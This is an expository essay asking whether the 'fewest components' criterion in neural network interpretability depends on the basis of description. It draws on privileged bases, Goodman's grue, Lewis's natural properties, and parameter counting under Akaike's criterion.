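# Does "Fewest Components" Depend on the Language of Description? Simplicity and Privileged Bases in Neural Networks

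## What has to be fixed before components can be counted

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs, using the numbers inside the network as well as its behaviour. Researchers usually begin by splitting the network into parts that they can study one at a time. Where several splits are possible, many of their methods favour the one that accounts for the behaviour with the fewest or simplest parts. However, the same network has many equivalent numerical descriptions, and the number of parts can depend on which description is used. A low count might therefore reflect structure in the network or only the coordinates somebody chose.

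How to split a network into components is itself an open problem. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the aim as carving a network at its joints. The obvious candidates (single neurons, attention heads, whole layers) often don't correspond to separate functions. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, doubt that a network must have one natural set of joints.

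### Weights, activations and axes

A neural network is a function with many adjustable constants, called weights. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. Activations are the intermediate values the network computes as it turns an input into an output, so they differ from input to input. At each stage the activations form a vector, a list of numbers that specifies a point in a space with one dimension per number.

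Most language models are transformers. For each token (a word or piece of a word) a transformer keeps one running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Attention blocks move information between tokens. Feed-forward blocks, also called MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons), work on each token separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write what an MLP adds to the residual stream as

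Δh = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

Here h is the residual stream vector, and W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ are the weights. The symbol σ stands for a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. W₁ typically maps h to a much longer vector, σ acts on each coordinate separately, and W₂ maps the result back. Each coordinate of the long hidden vector is an MLP neuron.

Writing a vector as a list of coordinates requires a basis, which is a set of axes. The native basis is the one in which the computer stores the activations, with one axis per unit, but an analyst can use other axes. A rotation is a change of basis that keeps all lengths and angles. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, stress that it therefore preserves the distance between every pair of points while reorganising the coordinates.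 But a rotation can turn a sparse description, which uses few active components, or few nonzero numbers, for any one input, into a dense one.

### Four points and two sets of axes

In a layer with two units, two inputs might produce the activations (3, 0) and (0, 2). Each has one nonzero coordinate in the native basis, so each needs only one component. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, so that they point along (1, 1) and (−1, 1), a point (x, y) gets the new coordinates (x + y)/√2 and (y − x)/√2, and both activations need two components. The activations (1, 1) and (1, −1) need two components each in the native basis but only one each in the rotated basis.

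| Native coordinates | Components | Coordinates after turning the axes 45° | Components |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 1 | (2.12, −2.12) | 2 |
| (0, 2) | 1 | (1.41, 1.41) | 2 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | (1.41, 0) | 1 |
| (1, −1) | 2 | (0, −1.41) | 1 |

Distances are the same in both systems. The points (3, 0) and (0, 2), for example, are √13, or about 3.61, apart in either one. But an analyst who has only the first two inputs will report that the native axes give the simpler account, while one who has only the last two will report the opposite. Over all four inputs, the two bases tie at six components.

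This doesn't make the count arbitrary. If the analyst searches every rotation for the one with the lowest count on the first two inputs, the search always ends at the same pair of directions, whichever axes it started from, because only axes that run through both points give one component each. The search finds a fact about the data, which is that these two activations lie at right angles to each other. But the analyst still has to decide which alternatives to consider, and they needn't be limited to pairs of axes at right angles. If the analyst admits all four directions in the table, every activation needs one component and the total drops from six to four, but the list of directions is longer, so picking one takes two bits instead of one. If the analyst keeps adding directions until every activation has its own, every count is one, but the "explanation" is then just a table of the data.

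### Parts, costs and fit

Counting components requires a list of admissible parts, a rule for how much each part adds to the count, and a standard for how well an explanation must fit. Papers in the field do not always state all three, and changing any of them can change which explanation counts as simplest.

The list of what counts as a component is the hardest choice to justify. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) distinguish parsimony, the number of entities an explanation posits, from two measures of length: the number of bits needed to write the explanation down, and the length of the shortest program that generates it (its Kolmogorov complexity). They call parsimony slippery because it is often unclear what counts as an entity. Nelson Goodman's invented predicate "grue" shows the same difficulty in philosophy, where the choice of basic predicates can decide which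 hypothesis looks simple.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also object that measuring parsimony by counting parts treats an intricate part the same as a trivial one. Description length, the number of bits needed to write something down in a stated code, can distinguish the two, but one must still specify what is being described. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) observe that most interpretability methods look for short descriptions, though of different things. Some shorten the description of a network's activations, while their own method shortens the description of the weights that matter for a given input. Bushnaq and colleagues grant that a short description of the weights is only a proxy for a short description of the computation, which is what researchers want to understand. They have no general measure of how computationally simple a component is.

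A measure of simplicity can also depend on the units used. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rewrite activations as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The number of active directions has no usable gradient for training, so the standard SAE penalises the total size of the coefficients instead. Barez and colleagues explain that its designers then have to fix the length of each dictionary direction. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty without changing the sum, by halving every coefficient and doubling the length of every direction.

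Even in two dimensions, the count depends on the standard of fit. Rotating the axes by one degree instead of 45 changes (3, 0) to roughly (2.9995, −0.052). A strict count then rises from one component to two, but it stays at one if the analyst tolerates an error of 0.1.

For real networks the usual test is ablation, which means removing or replacing a component to see whether the output changes. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, apply it to circuits, small sets of units and connections that are supposed to carry one behaviour. They replace every unit outside the circuit with its average activation and compute

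faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m measures the behaviour, for instance how strongly the model prefers "are" to "is" after a plural subject. M is the intact model, C is the model with only the circuit left working, and ∅ is the model with every unit replaced. A perfect circuit scores 1. A companion measure, completeness, is the same ratio when the circuit is replaced and the rest is left alone, and there a perfect circuit scores 0. A circuit of a hundred units at 95 per cent faithfulness and one of two hundred at 99 per cent are answers to different questions, and neither is "the" smallest circuit.

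Matching the output on each input may still be too weak a requirement. Bushnaq and colleagues imagine splitting a network's weights into one component per training example, each built to reproduce the right output on that example by itself. Each input then needs only one component and the fit is exact, but the components just store the table of data in the weights and have nothing to do with how the network works. The researchers therefore propose a stricter test, in which the output must still match when the unneeded components are removed in any combination, fully or partially, and not only when all of them are removed at once. They leave partly open how strict the test should be, because one that is too strict can reject decompositions that seem good.

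### Three claims behind the word "privileged"

The choice of list would be less free if there were a reason to prefer some axes to others. A privileged basis is one that the architecture, the training or the data makes different from a randomly rotated one. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words, as an example of a representation without a privileged basis. Applying any invertible linear map M to the embeddings and its inverse M⁻¹ to the weights that come next can change every coordinate of the embeddings, but the network still computes exactly what it did before, so its computation gives no reason to prefer the old axes to the new ones.

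A function that acts on each coordinate separately breaks this symmetry. ReLU turns the activation (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first turn the axes by 45 degrees, the same activation has coordinates (0, −1.41), and ReLU gives (0, 0), which is still (0, 0) after turning back. The network's computation therefore depends on which axes ReLU acts on, and in this sense MLP neurons form a privileged basis.

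But people also call a basis privileged because its axes recur across separately trained networks, or because the axes have meanings that people recognise. These claims differ from the one about computation, and evidence can support one of the three without supporting the others.

A network's axes can matter to its computation without recurring in other networks trained on the same task. In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) randomly rotated hidden layers of an image classifier and found that retraining the later layers could not recover the lost accuracy. Yet networks they trained from different random starting points did not converge to the same basis. Axes do recur under stronger conditions. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) call two networks weakly aligned at a layer if a linear map plus a constant shift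 turns one's activations into the other's, and strongly aligned if individual axes match one to one, up to rescaling. They prove that weak alignment at two neighbouring layers forces strong alignment at the earlier one, provided the task uses every axis there. The two results are compatible because ordinary trained networks can have more units than the task needs.

Recurrence also appears where that theorem doesn't apply. De Varda and colleagues found, in twelve language models, that the native axes of the residual stream match those of other models slightly but consistently better than rotated axes do. The architecture gives little reason to expect special axes there, because no function acts separately on the stream's coordinates. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) had already reported in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* that some of these coordinates take extreme values,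 and they suspected that the training procedure was the cause.

Elhage and colleagues point out that a privileged basis does not guarantee that recognisable features line up with its axes. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. A direction can also have an obvious meaning without following any axis. The direction from "man" to "woman" in a word embedding, for example, need not follow one. *Objective-Specific Privileged Bases via Full-Prefix Matryoshka Learning* (Talukder, Chlenski and Pe'er, 2026) defines a version of the term that also requires the axes to line up with the structure of the training objective. For counting, the computational sense is the most useful one to start from because it gives a reason to list neurons as parts before anyone can say what a given neuron stands for, though it does not ensure that the resulting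 explanation will be short.

### Where researchers count

The most direct way to count components is to count activations in the native basis, but one still has to choose which activations to count. In the language model Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues traced circuits for subject–verb agreement using either the MLP neurons or the coordinates of the MLP's output. The neuron circuits were about a hundred times smaller, even though the output is just the neuron activations multiplied by the matrix W₂, plus a constant. They propose that the neuron circuits are smaller because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes the neuron basis privileged, while nothing similar singles out the output coordinates.

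Other researchers count activations in a rotated or learned basis. An SAE approximates an activation vector h as Dz, where the columns of D are the dictionary directions and z is a list of coefficients, most of them zero. The dictionary usually has several times as many directions as h has coordinates. A dictionary that large is not strictly a basis, because the same vector can have more than one description. As with the four directions in the two-dimensional example, each input has fewer active parts, but they are drawn from a longer list.

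The remaining place to look for components is the weights, which Bushnaq and colleagues note form a single vector with no obvious division into parts. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) aims to split this vector into parameter components, which are vectors in weight space that add up to the original weights, so that the network uses as few of them as possible on any one input. "Faithfulness" here means that the components sum to the weights, whereas for Arora and colleagues it means that a circuit reproduces the behaviour. In Bushnaq and colleagues' later method, the smallest pieces each belong to a single weight matrix, and a clustering step can then merge them into larger components. A setting in that step trades the number of components against the complexity of each, so the final count depends partly on the value researchers choose.

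## Grue: how the choice of predicates decides which hypothesis looks simple

Philosophers of science faced the problem of choosing a list of parts long before anyone counted components in a network, because to explain why scientists prefer simple theories they had to say what makes a theory simple. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* distinguishes parsimony, here the number of kinds of thing a theory postulates, from elegance, the number and conciseness of its basic principles. Counting kinds requires deciding what counts as one kind. Elegance also depends on a vocabulary, because a principle has a length only in some language. Goodman's "grue" shows that changing the vocabulary can reverse which of two hypotheses is simpler.

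### The evidence fits two hypotheses

Goodman started from David Hume's account of induction, the step from observed cases to unobserved ones. Hume held that when one kind of event has often followed another, people form a habit of expecting it to do so again. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, a book based on his 1953 London lectures, Goodman (1983) objected that people form such habits from some regularities and ignore others. For example, every word his audience had heard from him so far came before the final sentence of the lecture, but this gave them no reason to expect that every word he went on to say would also come before it.

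Goodman defined two new predicates to show how hard it is to say which regularities matter. Both refer to a future time t, such as the start of 2050.

- A thing is grue if someone examines it before t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue.
- A thing is bleen if someone examines it before t and it is blue, or if nobody examines it before t and it is green.

A stone does not have to change colour to be grue. A green emerald that a jeweller examined last year is grue, and an emerald that stays in the ground until after t is grue only if it is blue. Some philosophers use a variant in which a thing is grue before t if it is green, and grue from t onward if it is blue. Under that definition, a stone that stays green changes from grue to bleen at t. The two definitions raise much the same puzzle.

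In *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What Is New*, Norton (2006) states the rule of induction that leads to the problem: the fact that some As are B confirms that all As are B. The argument then has four steps.

1. Every emerald examined so far has been green.
2. All those examinations took place before t, so every emerald examined so far has also been grue.
3. By the rule, the same stones confirm "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well.
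4. If anyone examines a new emerald after t, the green hypothesis implies that it will be green and the grue hypothesis that it will be blue.

The rule therefore supports two incompatible predictions from the same evidence. Norton points out that it was known before Goodman that a pattern can continue in more than one way. In 1874 the economist and logician William Stanley Jevons listed number patterns that hold for a while and then break down. Goodman added an argument, based on a symmetry between the two pairs of predicates, that no rule of induction can pick the right continuation.

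### Why the mention of a time does not settle it

Green is simpler than grue only for someone who starts with green and blue, because they have to mention a time to define grue. Someone who starts with grue and bleen has to mention that time to define green and blue instead.

| Starting from green and blue | Starting from grue and bleen |
|---|---|
| grue = green if examined before t, otherwise blue | green = grue if examined before t, otherwise bleen |
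| bleen = blue if examined before t, otherwise green | blue = bleen if examined before t, otherwise grue |

If we swap green with grue and blue with bleen, each column turns into the other. In the language of green and blue, "all emeralds are green" takes four words, while its rival, "all emeralds are green if examined before t and blue otherwise", takes eleven. In the language of grue and bleen, the rival takes four words and the ordinary hypothesis eleven. The rotated axes in the two-dimensional example behaved the same way.

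Norton notes that for any definition of "same" in terms of green and blue, a speaker of grue and bleen can give the matching definition and reach the opposite verdict. Saying that green things stay the same across t and grue things do not therefore gives no reason to prefer green. Gemes (1987), in *The World in Itself*, raises a similar problem for the claim that the future will resemble the past in most respects. For any predicate P that we expect to carry over, he shows how to build a partner that we don't expect to carry over, which applies to P things before t and to non-P things afterwards. There are at least as many respects of this kind as of the ordinary kind, so "most respects" gives no support to the ordinary ones.

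### Any theory in one line

A coined word can absorb a whole theory as easily as a colour. Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, ran into this while defending an account of laws of nature. On this account, the laws are the regularities that belong to the best system of truths about the world, and the best system is the one that best combines simplicity with information content. Lewis then supposed that S is any system you like, and that F is a predicate that applies to all and only the things in possible worlds where S holds, a possible world being a complete way that things could be. The single axiom

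∀x Fx ("everything is F")

now has the same content as S. If F may serve as a basic predicate, maximal simplicity costs nothing. The best system might as well include every truth, and then every regularity is a law, however accidental. Lewis took this to be plainly wrong.

Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's new riddle of induction*, uses equations to make the same point. Any set of laws can take the form Ξ = 0 if Ξ is a symbol coined for the purpose. With the two equations x = 2y and y = 3, for instance, we can let

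Ξ = (x − 2y)² + (y − 3)²

For real numbers, Ξ is zero only when both equations hold, so the single law Ξ = 0 can replace the two original laws. The same method could combine two hundred laws into one. Parsimony has the same problem, because a theorist can introduce one kind of entity that stands for the union of all the others. Similarly, an analyst of a neural network can declare the whole network to be a single component.

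We could add the length of the new symbol's definition to the length of the theory. This is a sensible rule, and it adds a lot of length to a theory that uses Ξ. But the definition has to be in some language, and the basic words of that language add no length because they need no definition. If the basic words are grue and bleen, then green and blue are the words that need definitions. The same dependence on language arises when statisticians count a curve's adjustable parameters after transforming the variables, and when computer scientists measure the length of programs in a language with grue-like primitives.

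"All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" predict different things about unexamined stones, so the choice between them affects what we should expect to happen. Ξ = 0 and the original equations make exactly the same predictions, and choosing between them affects only how complicated the theory looks. Two decompositions of a network that agree on every tested input but disagree on others are like green and grue, while a change of axes that preserves the network's function is more like Ξ. A reply to Goodman can solve one of these problems without solving the other.

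### Entrenchment

Goodman's own solution was to favor the predicate that people have used more in past predictions, a record he called entrenchment. He called a hypothesis projectible, meaning fit to extend from examined cases to new ones, if it has some positive cases, no negative cases and some cases still to check, and if every hypothesis that conflicts with it is overridden. Before t, the green and grue hypotheses both meet the conditions about cases. But people have made many predictions with "green" and almost none with "grue", so the green hypothesis overrides the grue hypothesis.

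This reply does not appeal to simplicity, and Goodman said openly that it concerns human practice. He thought the line between valid and invalid predictions depends on how people have described the world in words. He considered it a mistake to ask for a deeper guarantee, because even in deductive logic we justify rules by the inferences we accept and justify inferences by the rules they follow.

But it is unclear how to measure entrenchment. Scorzato asks whether an experiment that someone can repeat at home thousands of times a day should weigh as much as one at CERN that took twenty years to prepare. It is also unclear when a past hypothesis counts as the same as a current one, since the assumptions around it have usually changed. Even with a good measure, the rule would wrongly favour an old theory with many ad hoc repairs over a new one that is simple and accurate.

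The objection to entrenchment that bears most directly on counting components is that it depends on which predicates speakers have used in the past. A community with a long record of predictions about grue things would use the same rule to reach the opposite conclusion. In networks, entrenchment would favour single neurons over a recently learned dictionary of directions because researchers have talked about neurons for longer. That may be a convenient convention, but it is not evidence of how the network works.

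### Natural properties

Lewis wanted the world to determine which predicates are basic, so his remedy for "everything is F" was to require that a system's basic vocabulary name only perfectly natural properties. On his view, any class of things, however miscellaneous, corresponds to a property, so properties "carve reality at the joints—and everywhere else as well" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to David Lewis's Metaphysics*). Only a small minority are perfectly natural. Things that share all their perfectly natural properties are exact duplicates, and physics tries to list these properties. The predicate F fails the requirement, so Lewis can compare systems by writing each in its simplest permitted form. He admitted that it is still hard to say what makes a formulation simple, but he no longer thought the problem insoluble once the vocabulary was fixed.

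If there are natural properties, the ranking of theories no longer depends on the speaker's language, but it is difficult to find out which properties are natural. Gemes objects that believers in natural properties have exchanged a question about what exists for a question about how we know it. They may be right that only some predicates name real properties, but they still need a reason to think that "green" is closer to naming one than "grue" is.

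Lewis did say how we discover natural properties. He described them and the laws as a package deal. Physicists posit properties such as the "colours" of quarks because they can't find a satisfactory system of laws without them. For Lewis, a satisfactory system is both simple and informative, so simplicity is part of the evidence for the vocabulary that was supposed to define it. Someone with no independent access to the natural properties therefore cannot use his remedy to choose between two vocabularies. This does not refute Lewis, who never held that properties are natural because they yield simple laws. Eddon and Meacham, in *No Work For a Theory of Universals*, look for versions of his account of laws that do without perfectly natural properties.

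Gemes considers three places where there might be independent evidence, using the variant of grue in which a stone can change from grue to bleen.

Microstructure is the most promising way to distinguish green from grue. Suppose that all green things have a microstructure X and all blue things have a microstructure Y. A stone that turns from green to blue at t then changes its microstructure, while one that goes from grue to bleen at t need not. Gemes answers by defining a microstructure greX, which is X before t and Y from t onwards, so the stone that turns from green to blue has greX throughout.

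Learning may also distinguish "green" from "grue". Humans can learn "green" from someone who points at examples, but not "grue". Gemes imagines a person whose body will change at t so that blue things then look to them the way green things did before. This person could learn "grue" from such examples, but not "green".

The remaining candidate is survival. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine suggested that creatures that sort things into badly chosen kinds tend to die before they reproduce. Gemes invents the "pawberry", a strawberry before t and a nightshade berry afterwards. Anyone who goes on eating pawberries will be poisoned after t, unless their body changes at t so that nightshade nourishes them and strawberries poison them. Gemes concludes that kinds are natural only for particular agents.

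The last two cases look like cheating, because the imagined people change at t and we do not. Gemes replies that this is true only in our physiological vocabulary, and that in a grue-like physiology they stay the same and we change. The argument therefore involves rewriting the vocabulary of colour, then of microstructure, then of physiology, and at each stage the symmetry is incomplete until a further science is rewritten.

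### Rewriting all of science

Norton thinks there are two situations to consider at the end of that process, and that Goodman's puzzle creates no new difficulty in either.

In the ordinary case we rewrite only some of our vocabulary, and the rest of science contains facts that distinguish the two versions. Gems of one type generally share physical properties such as colour, but not grue-like properties. We can therefore infer from some green emeralds that all emeralds are green, but we can't make the matching inference for grue. This choice depends on facts from chemistry and gemology and needs no general principle of simplicity. However, we know those facts only through earlier inductions. Norton accepts this and says that it leaves us with Hume's old problem of how any evidence can support one continuation over another. He claims only that grue adds nothing to that problem.

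In the other situation, we rewrite everything, so no facts are left over to favour either version. Norton argues that we should then stop thinking of the two versions as rivals. Physicists already treat many descriptions this way. In Newton's theory, adding the same constant to the gravitational potential everywhere changes its value at every point without changing how any planet moves, because only differences in potential affect motion. Physicists conclude that both sets of values describe the same field.

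Norton could not find a simple way to swap green and blue throughout physics, so he used a related change. Suppose that at time t every length doubles, every duration doubles and every mass halves. The speed of light is a length divided by a duration, so its numerical value stays the same. Planck's constant, which links the energy of light to its frequency, has units of mass × length² / time, and ½ × 2² / 2 = 1, so it is also unchanged. In the new description, an emerald that reflected green light at 550 terahertz before t reflects infrared light at 275 terahertz afterwards. But every clock has slowed down by the same factor and every prism has changed to match, so no measurement can reveal the difference. "All emeralds are green" is true in the old description, and "all emeralds are green before t and infrared afterwards" is true in the new one. The two statements do not conflict, just as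 giving a length as 1 in inches does not conflict with giving it as 2.54 in centimetres.

The example also shows how hard it is to get a complete symmetry. The gravitational constant would come out four times as large, so an experiment with gravity would reveal the change, and Norton has to imagine a world without gravity. His other example is even more contrived. He supposes that every emerald is either a sphere or a carving of a left or right hand, and that each sits in its own separate space, so that nobody can carry a glove from one to another to compare them. "All emeralds are right-handed" and "all emeralds are right-handed if reported before t and left-handed otherwise" then both amount to the claim that no emerald is a sphere.

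This is a good answer to the puzzle about prediction, but it helps less with the puzzle about simplicity. Norton's argument concerns descriptions that use the same sentences with the terms exchanged, and such descriptions have the same length. Ξ = 0 and the equations it replaces also describe the same facts, but Ξ = 0 is much shorter. Learning that two descriptions are equivalent does not tell us which to use when we measure complexity, and if anything it removes a reason for choosing. The same is true when an analyst rotates the axes of a network and adjusts the weights to compensate.

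Norton also warns that being able to translate between two descriptions does not guarantee that they describe the same facts. In suitable units, the gravitational potential at distance r from a unit mass is −1/r, and the electrostatic potential at distance r from a unit charge is +1/r. Multiplying by −1 turns one formula into the other, but one describes gravity and the other electrostatics. Whether a translation preserves the facts depends on what the symbols stand for.

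### Measurement

Scorzato bases the choice of predicates on measurement. He builds on the work of the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, who represented concepts as regions in a space of qualities and argued that natural properties form convex regions, where the straight line between any two points stays inside the region. Scorzato requires convexity only of the small region of uncertainty around a single direct measurement. For example, a single direct thermometer reading can be 20 ± 1 °C but not "either 20 ± 1 or 30 ± 1 °C".

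Suppose someone measures the colour of an emerald very close to t. The measurement has some uncertainty in both wavelength and time, so the possible values form one small box when plotted on those axes. If we translate the result into grue and bleen, the part of the box before t falls under grue and the part after t falls under bleen, so the box splits in two. We could draw a larger box around both pieces, but that would make the measurement less precise. Grue can still be measured with a colour meter and a clock, but the instruments don't measure it directly.

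A more practical problem is that, long after t, nobody can say which emeralds in a green collection are grue unless someone recorded when they were first examined. Scorzato extends this to a satirical conspiracy theory that the German city of Bielefeld does not exist, so everyone who claims to have lived there is lying. A believer could shorten the theory by coining "Ξ-people" for everyone except those who say they lived in Bielefeld, and stating that Ξ-people rarely lie. But to use this word throughout science without losing precision, researchers would have to ask the respondents in every survey whether they had lived in Bielefeld.

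These restrictions lead to a definition of complexity:

C(M) = min length[P(M′)], taken over all M′ equivalent to M

Here M is a theory, P(M′) is the list of assumptions of a reformulation M′, and "equivalent" means that they have the same logical consequences and allow the same measurements with the same precision. The minimum ranges over every language. Without the condition on measurement, the minimum would always be the length of Ξ = 0. The condition normally rules out that formulation, because nobody can report direct measurements of Ξ as a central value with an error bar without losing the original precision.

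The reason for preferring green is now a fact about instruments, and a new instrument is harder to build than a new word is to coin. But convexity alone does not favor green. Gemes's imagined observer, who senses grue directly, would start with one box in the space of grue and time, and translating it into green and blue would split it. The asymmetry comes from what we can measure directly, and Scorzato concedes that the line between direct and derived measurements is largely conventional. Each theory must include an explicit assumption about which measurements are direct, and evidence can test that assumption only together with the rest of the theory. He also says that scientists usually estimate a theory's complexity from its existing formulation in ordinary scientific language, since a complete search for shorter formulations is impractical. In practice, then, history still has some influence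 on which theories are judged simple. Scorzato reports no counterexample to his account of how scientists choose theories, though the published case studies he lists in its support are his own.

The proposal gives little help in choosing a network's axes, even if it works for emeralds. Researchers can read a network's activations in a rotated basis with practically the same precision as in the native one. Rotation also keeps every convex region convex, so the test that excludes grue does not exclude a rotated basis.

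We can't use a preference for short descriptions to choose the language of description, because a speaker of grue and bleen can apply the same preference and predict that emeralds will be blue. Anyone who calls a hypothesis the simplest, or a set of components the smallest, needs a reason for using their vocabulary that would still hold if it made descriptions longer. For colours, the instruments we have may be such a reason. For a network, one candidate is the nonlinear function that makes the neuron basis privileged, because it singles out the same axes regardless of how many components a description in that basis needs.

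## Counting adjustable parameters when the variables are transformed

Scientists who fit curves to data apply a version of "fewest components" when they prefer, among the curves that fit, one from the family with the fewest adjustable parameters. A family is a set of curves that share a formula, such as the straight lines y = a + bx. Larski's thesis on model selection defines an adjustable parameter as a constant for which every change of value gives a different member of the family. Straight lines have two, a and b, while the family y = a + bx + cx² has three. The rule can give different predictions when somebody rewrites the data in new variables, even though it looks more objective than counting the words in a sentence about emeralds.

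### Two straight lines through the same points

Suppose a vehicle travels at 1 kilometre per minute when it pulls one trailer and at half a kilometre per minute when it pulls two. If x is the number of trailers and y is the speed, the data are the points (1, 1) and (2, 1/2). The straight line through them is y = 3/2 − x/2, which predicts that the vehicle will not move with three trailers. But we could equally well have recorded the minutes taken per kilometre, z = 1/y. The points are then (1, 1) and (2, 2), and the line through them is z = x. This line predicts 3 minutes per kilometre for three trailers, or a speed of 1/3 kilometre per minute.

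Both families have two parameters and both lines fit perfectly, so neither the count nor the fit favours one prediction over the other. A straight line in z is the curve y = 1/(a + bx), and a straight line in y is likewise the curve z = 1/(a + bx). Someone who started with y could therefore object that the line in z is more complicated, but someone who started with z could make the same objection to the line in y. Norton, in *The Material Theory of Induction*, notes that people compare cars both by speed and by the time they take over a fixed distance, and that fitting the same family of curves to each will generally give different results.

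In *Gruesome Simplicity*, Priest (1976) used transformed variables to argue against the general rule of predicting from the simplest curve. To follow the rule, we must first choose our variables, and people who choose different ones can make conflicting predictions from the same data, even if each can calculate the other's variables from their own.

We can make "draw the straight line" yield any prediction we like by changing the variable we plot. Let w = y − cx² for any fixed number c. At our two points w equals 1 − c and 1/2 − 4c, and the straight line through these values reaches −7c at x = 3. To convert back to y we add 9c, which gives y = 2c. The prediction is the original 0 when c = 0, 1/3 when c = 1/6, and 100 when c = 50. The variable w can also have a physical meaning. If x is a time and y a position, w is the position as measured from a vehicle with constant acceleration 2c.

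Collecting more points does not remove the problem. Norton simulated data from the line y = x, with very little noise, for x between 0 and 0.9. He then replaced x with u = arcsin x, which turns the true curve into

y = sin u = u − u³/6 + u⁵/120 − …

This series never ends, so no polynomial in u can equal the true curve. The best polynomials of degree one to four fit the data well but became inaccurate as soon as Norton extended them beyond the data. If y = u had been the true curve, polynomials in x would have had the same problem.

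### What Akaike's theorem estimates

Real data usually contain noise, and a family with more parameters can bend further towards it. This is called overfitting. In 1994 the philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober argued that a theorem by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike explains why fewer parameters help, and by how much. The theorem is about families of probability distributions, so "straight lines" here includes an assumption about how the errors are distributed. In Norton's statement of the criterion, we should choose the family with the highest value of

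log L − d

where L is the likelihood, the probability that the family's best-fitting member gives to the observed data, and d is the number of adjustable parameters. (Akaike multiplied this by −2 and looked for the lowest value.)

The quantity estimates how well the fitted member would do, on average, on new data sets of the same size from the same source. If g is the true distribution, f is the fitted one and D stands for a whole data set, this average is

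∫ g(D) log f(D) dD

Forster and Sober called this quantity predictive accuracy. It is highest when f equals g, and otherwise falls short of that maximum by the Kullback–Leibler discrepancy between the two distributions.

Norton's example of a random sample of 100 people, 57 of them female, can show where the penalty d comes from. One family contains only the distribution in which half the population is female, so d = 0. The other lets the share p take any value, so d = 1, and its best-fitting member has p = 0.57. On this sample, log L is 0.98 higher for p = 0.57 than for p = 0.5. But if the true share is one half, p = 0.57 will do worse than p = 0.5 on new samples of 100, by 0.99 on average. Most samples would be closer to one half than this one, so the gain on the old sample and the loss on new ones are each about 0.5 when averaged over all samples. The old sample therefore overstates the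 fitted member's accuracy by about 1 on average, and each further parameter adds about 1 more. Here the criterion selects the simpler family, because the gain of 0.98 is less than the penalty of 1. With 58 females, the gain would have been 1.29, and the criterion would have selected the family with the adjustable parameter.

As Norton explains, this derivation assumes that the true distribution belongs to the family under test and that the sample is large enough for the central limit theorem to apply. It does not assume that nature is simple. The penalty grows with d because it corrects for the error from fitting noisy data, and that error grows with d.

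### De Vito's charge and Forster's reply

De Vito (1997), in *A Gruesome Problem for the Curve-Fitting Solution*, objected that Forster and Sober's method works only if we can already choose between ways of conceptualising the world. Larski distinguishes two claims in the paper, that the number of parameters in a hypothesis is a matter of convention and that there is no a priori way to assign any given hypothesis to the right family of curves.

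De Vito supported the first claim with the example of grue, treating the time t as a parameter of the grue hypothesis in one language and of the green hypothesis in the other. De Vito also described a change of coordinates that was supposed to turn a family of parabolas into straight lines and a family of straight lines into parabolas.

Forster replied in 1999 that t is not an adjustable parameter, because the definition of grue fixes its value. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" are each a family with one member, so d = 0 for both in either language. If we make the date adjustable, every date later than our last observation fits equally well, so there is no single best-fitting value for noise to distort and the theorem does not apply. Forster accepted that Akaike's criterion therefore cannot solve Goodman's puzzle.

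On changes of coordinates, Forster argued that "number of adjustable parameters" is only a loose name for the quantity in the theorem. That quantity depends on how far noise makes the fitted distribution stray from the best one in the family, and in ordinary cases it equals the number of independent directions in which the distribution can stray. Renaming the distributions does not affect it. In the example of the sample, we could replace p with the odds, p/(1 − p). The best-fitting value changes from 0.57 to 1.33, but it picks out the same distribution, which has the same advantage of 0.98 and the same penalty of 1. If we write p as a product ab, the formula has two letters but d is still 1, because only the product affects the probabilities. (The weights of a neural network can be redundant in a similar way.)

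Bonk (2023), in *Functionspaces, simplicity and curve fitting*, objects to merging letters like this. In a law of the form ab/r², a and b might be the masses of two bodies, and it seems ad hoc to treat them as one quantity just to suit a theory of model selection. Bonk also points out that biologists compare two formulas for salmon growth that have the same number of parameters but do not look equally simple. These are good reasons to doubt that d measures everything scientists mean by simplicity, but they don't make d ambiguous. If the data depend only on the product ab, the family has one dimension there, and if other measurements bear on a and b separately, the family of distributions over all the data has two.

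The reply depends on translating the whole distribution, including the errors. If a speed is 0.5 ± 0.1, the corresponding time lies between 1.67 and 2.5, which is not symmetric around 2. An analyst who switches from speeds to times but still assumes symmetric errors has changed the family. If they translate the errors correctly, log L changes by the same amount for every family, so the ranking stays the same.

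The translation must also be smooth in both directions. We can make a family with two parameters seem to have one by alternating the digits of the two numbers, so that 0.1357 and 0.2468 become 0.12345678. But this code is not smooth, because changing one number slightly, from 0.4999 to 0.5000, makes the combined number jump. Marginal Revolution's *A One Parameter Equation That Can Exactly Fit Any Scatter Plot* (2018) describes a more extreme example, Steven Piantadosi's formula with one parameter that can fit any set of points as closely as we like. The parameter has to encode all the information in the data, so fitting a hundred points to ten binary digits each takes about a thousand binary digits. For such a family d is 1, but a penalty of 1 is far too small, because Akaike's derivation relies on the likelihood having a single smooth peak near the best value, and here it has a huge number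 of narrow peaks.

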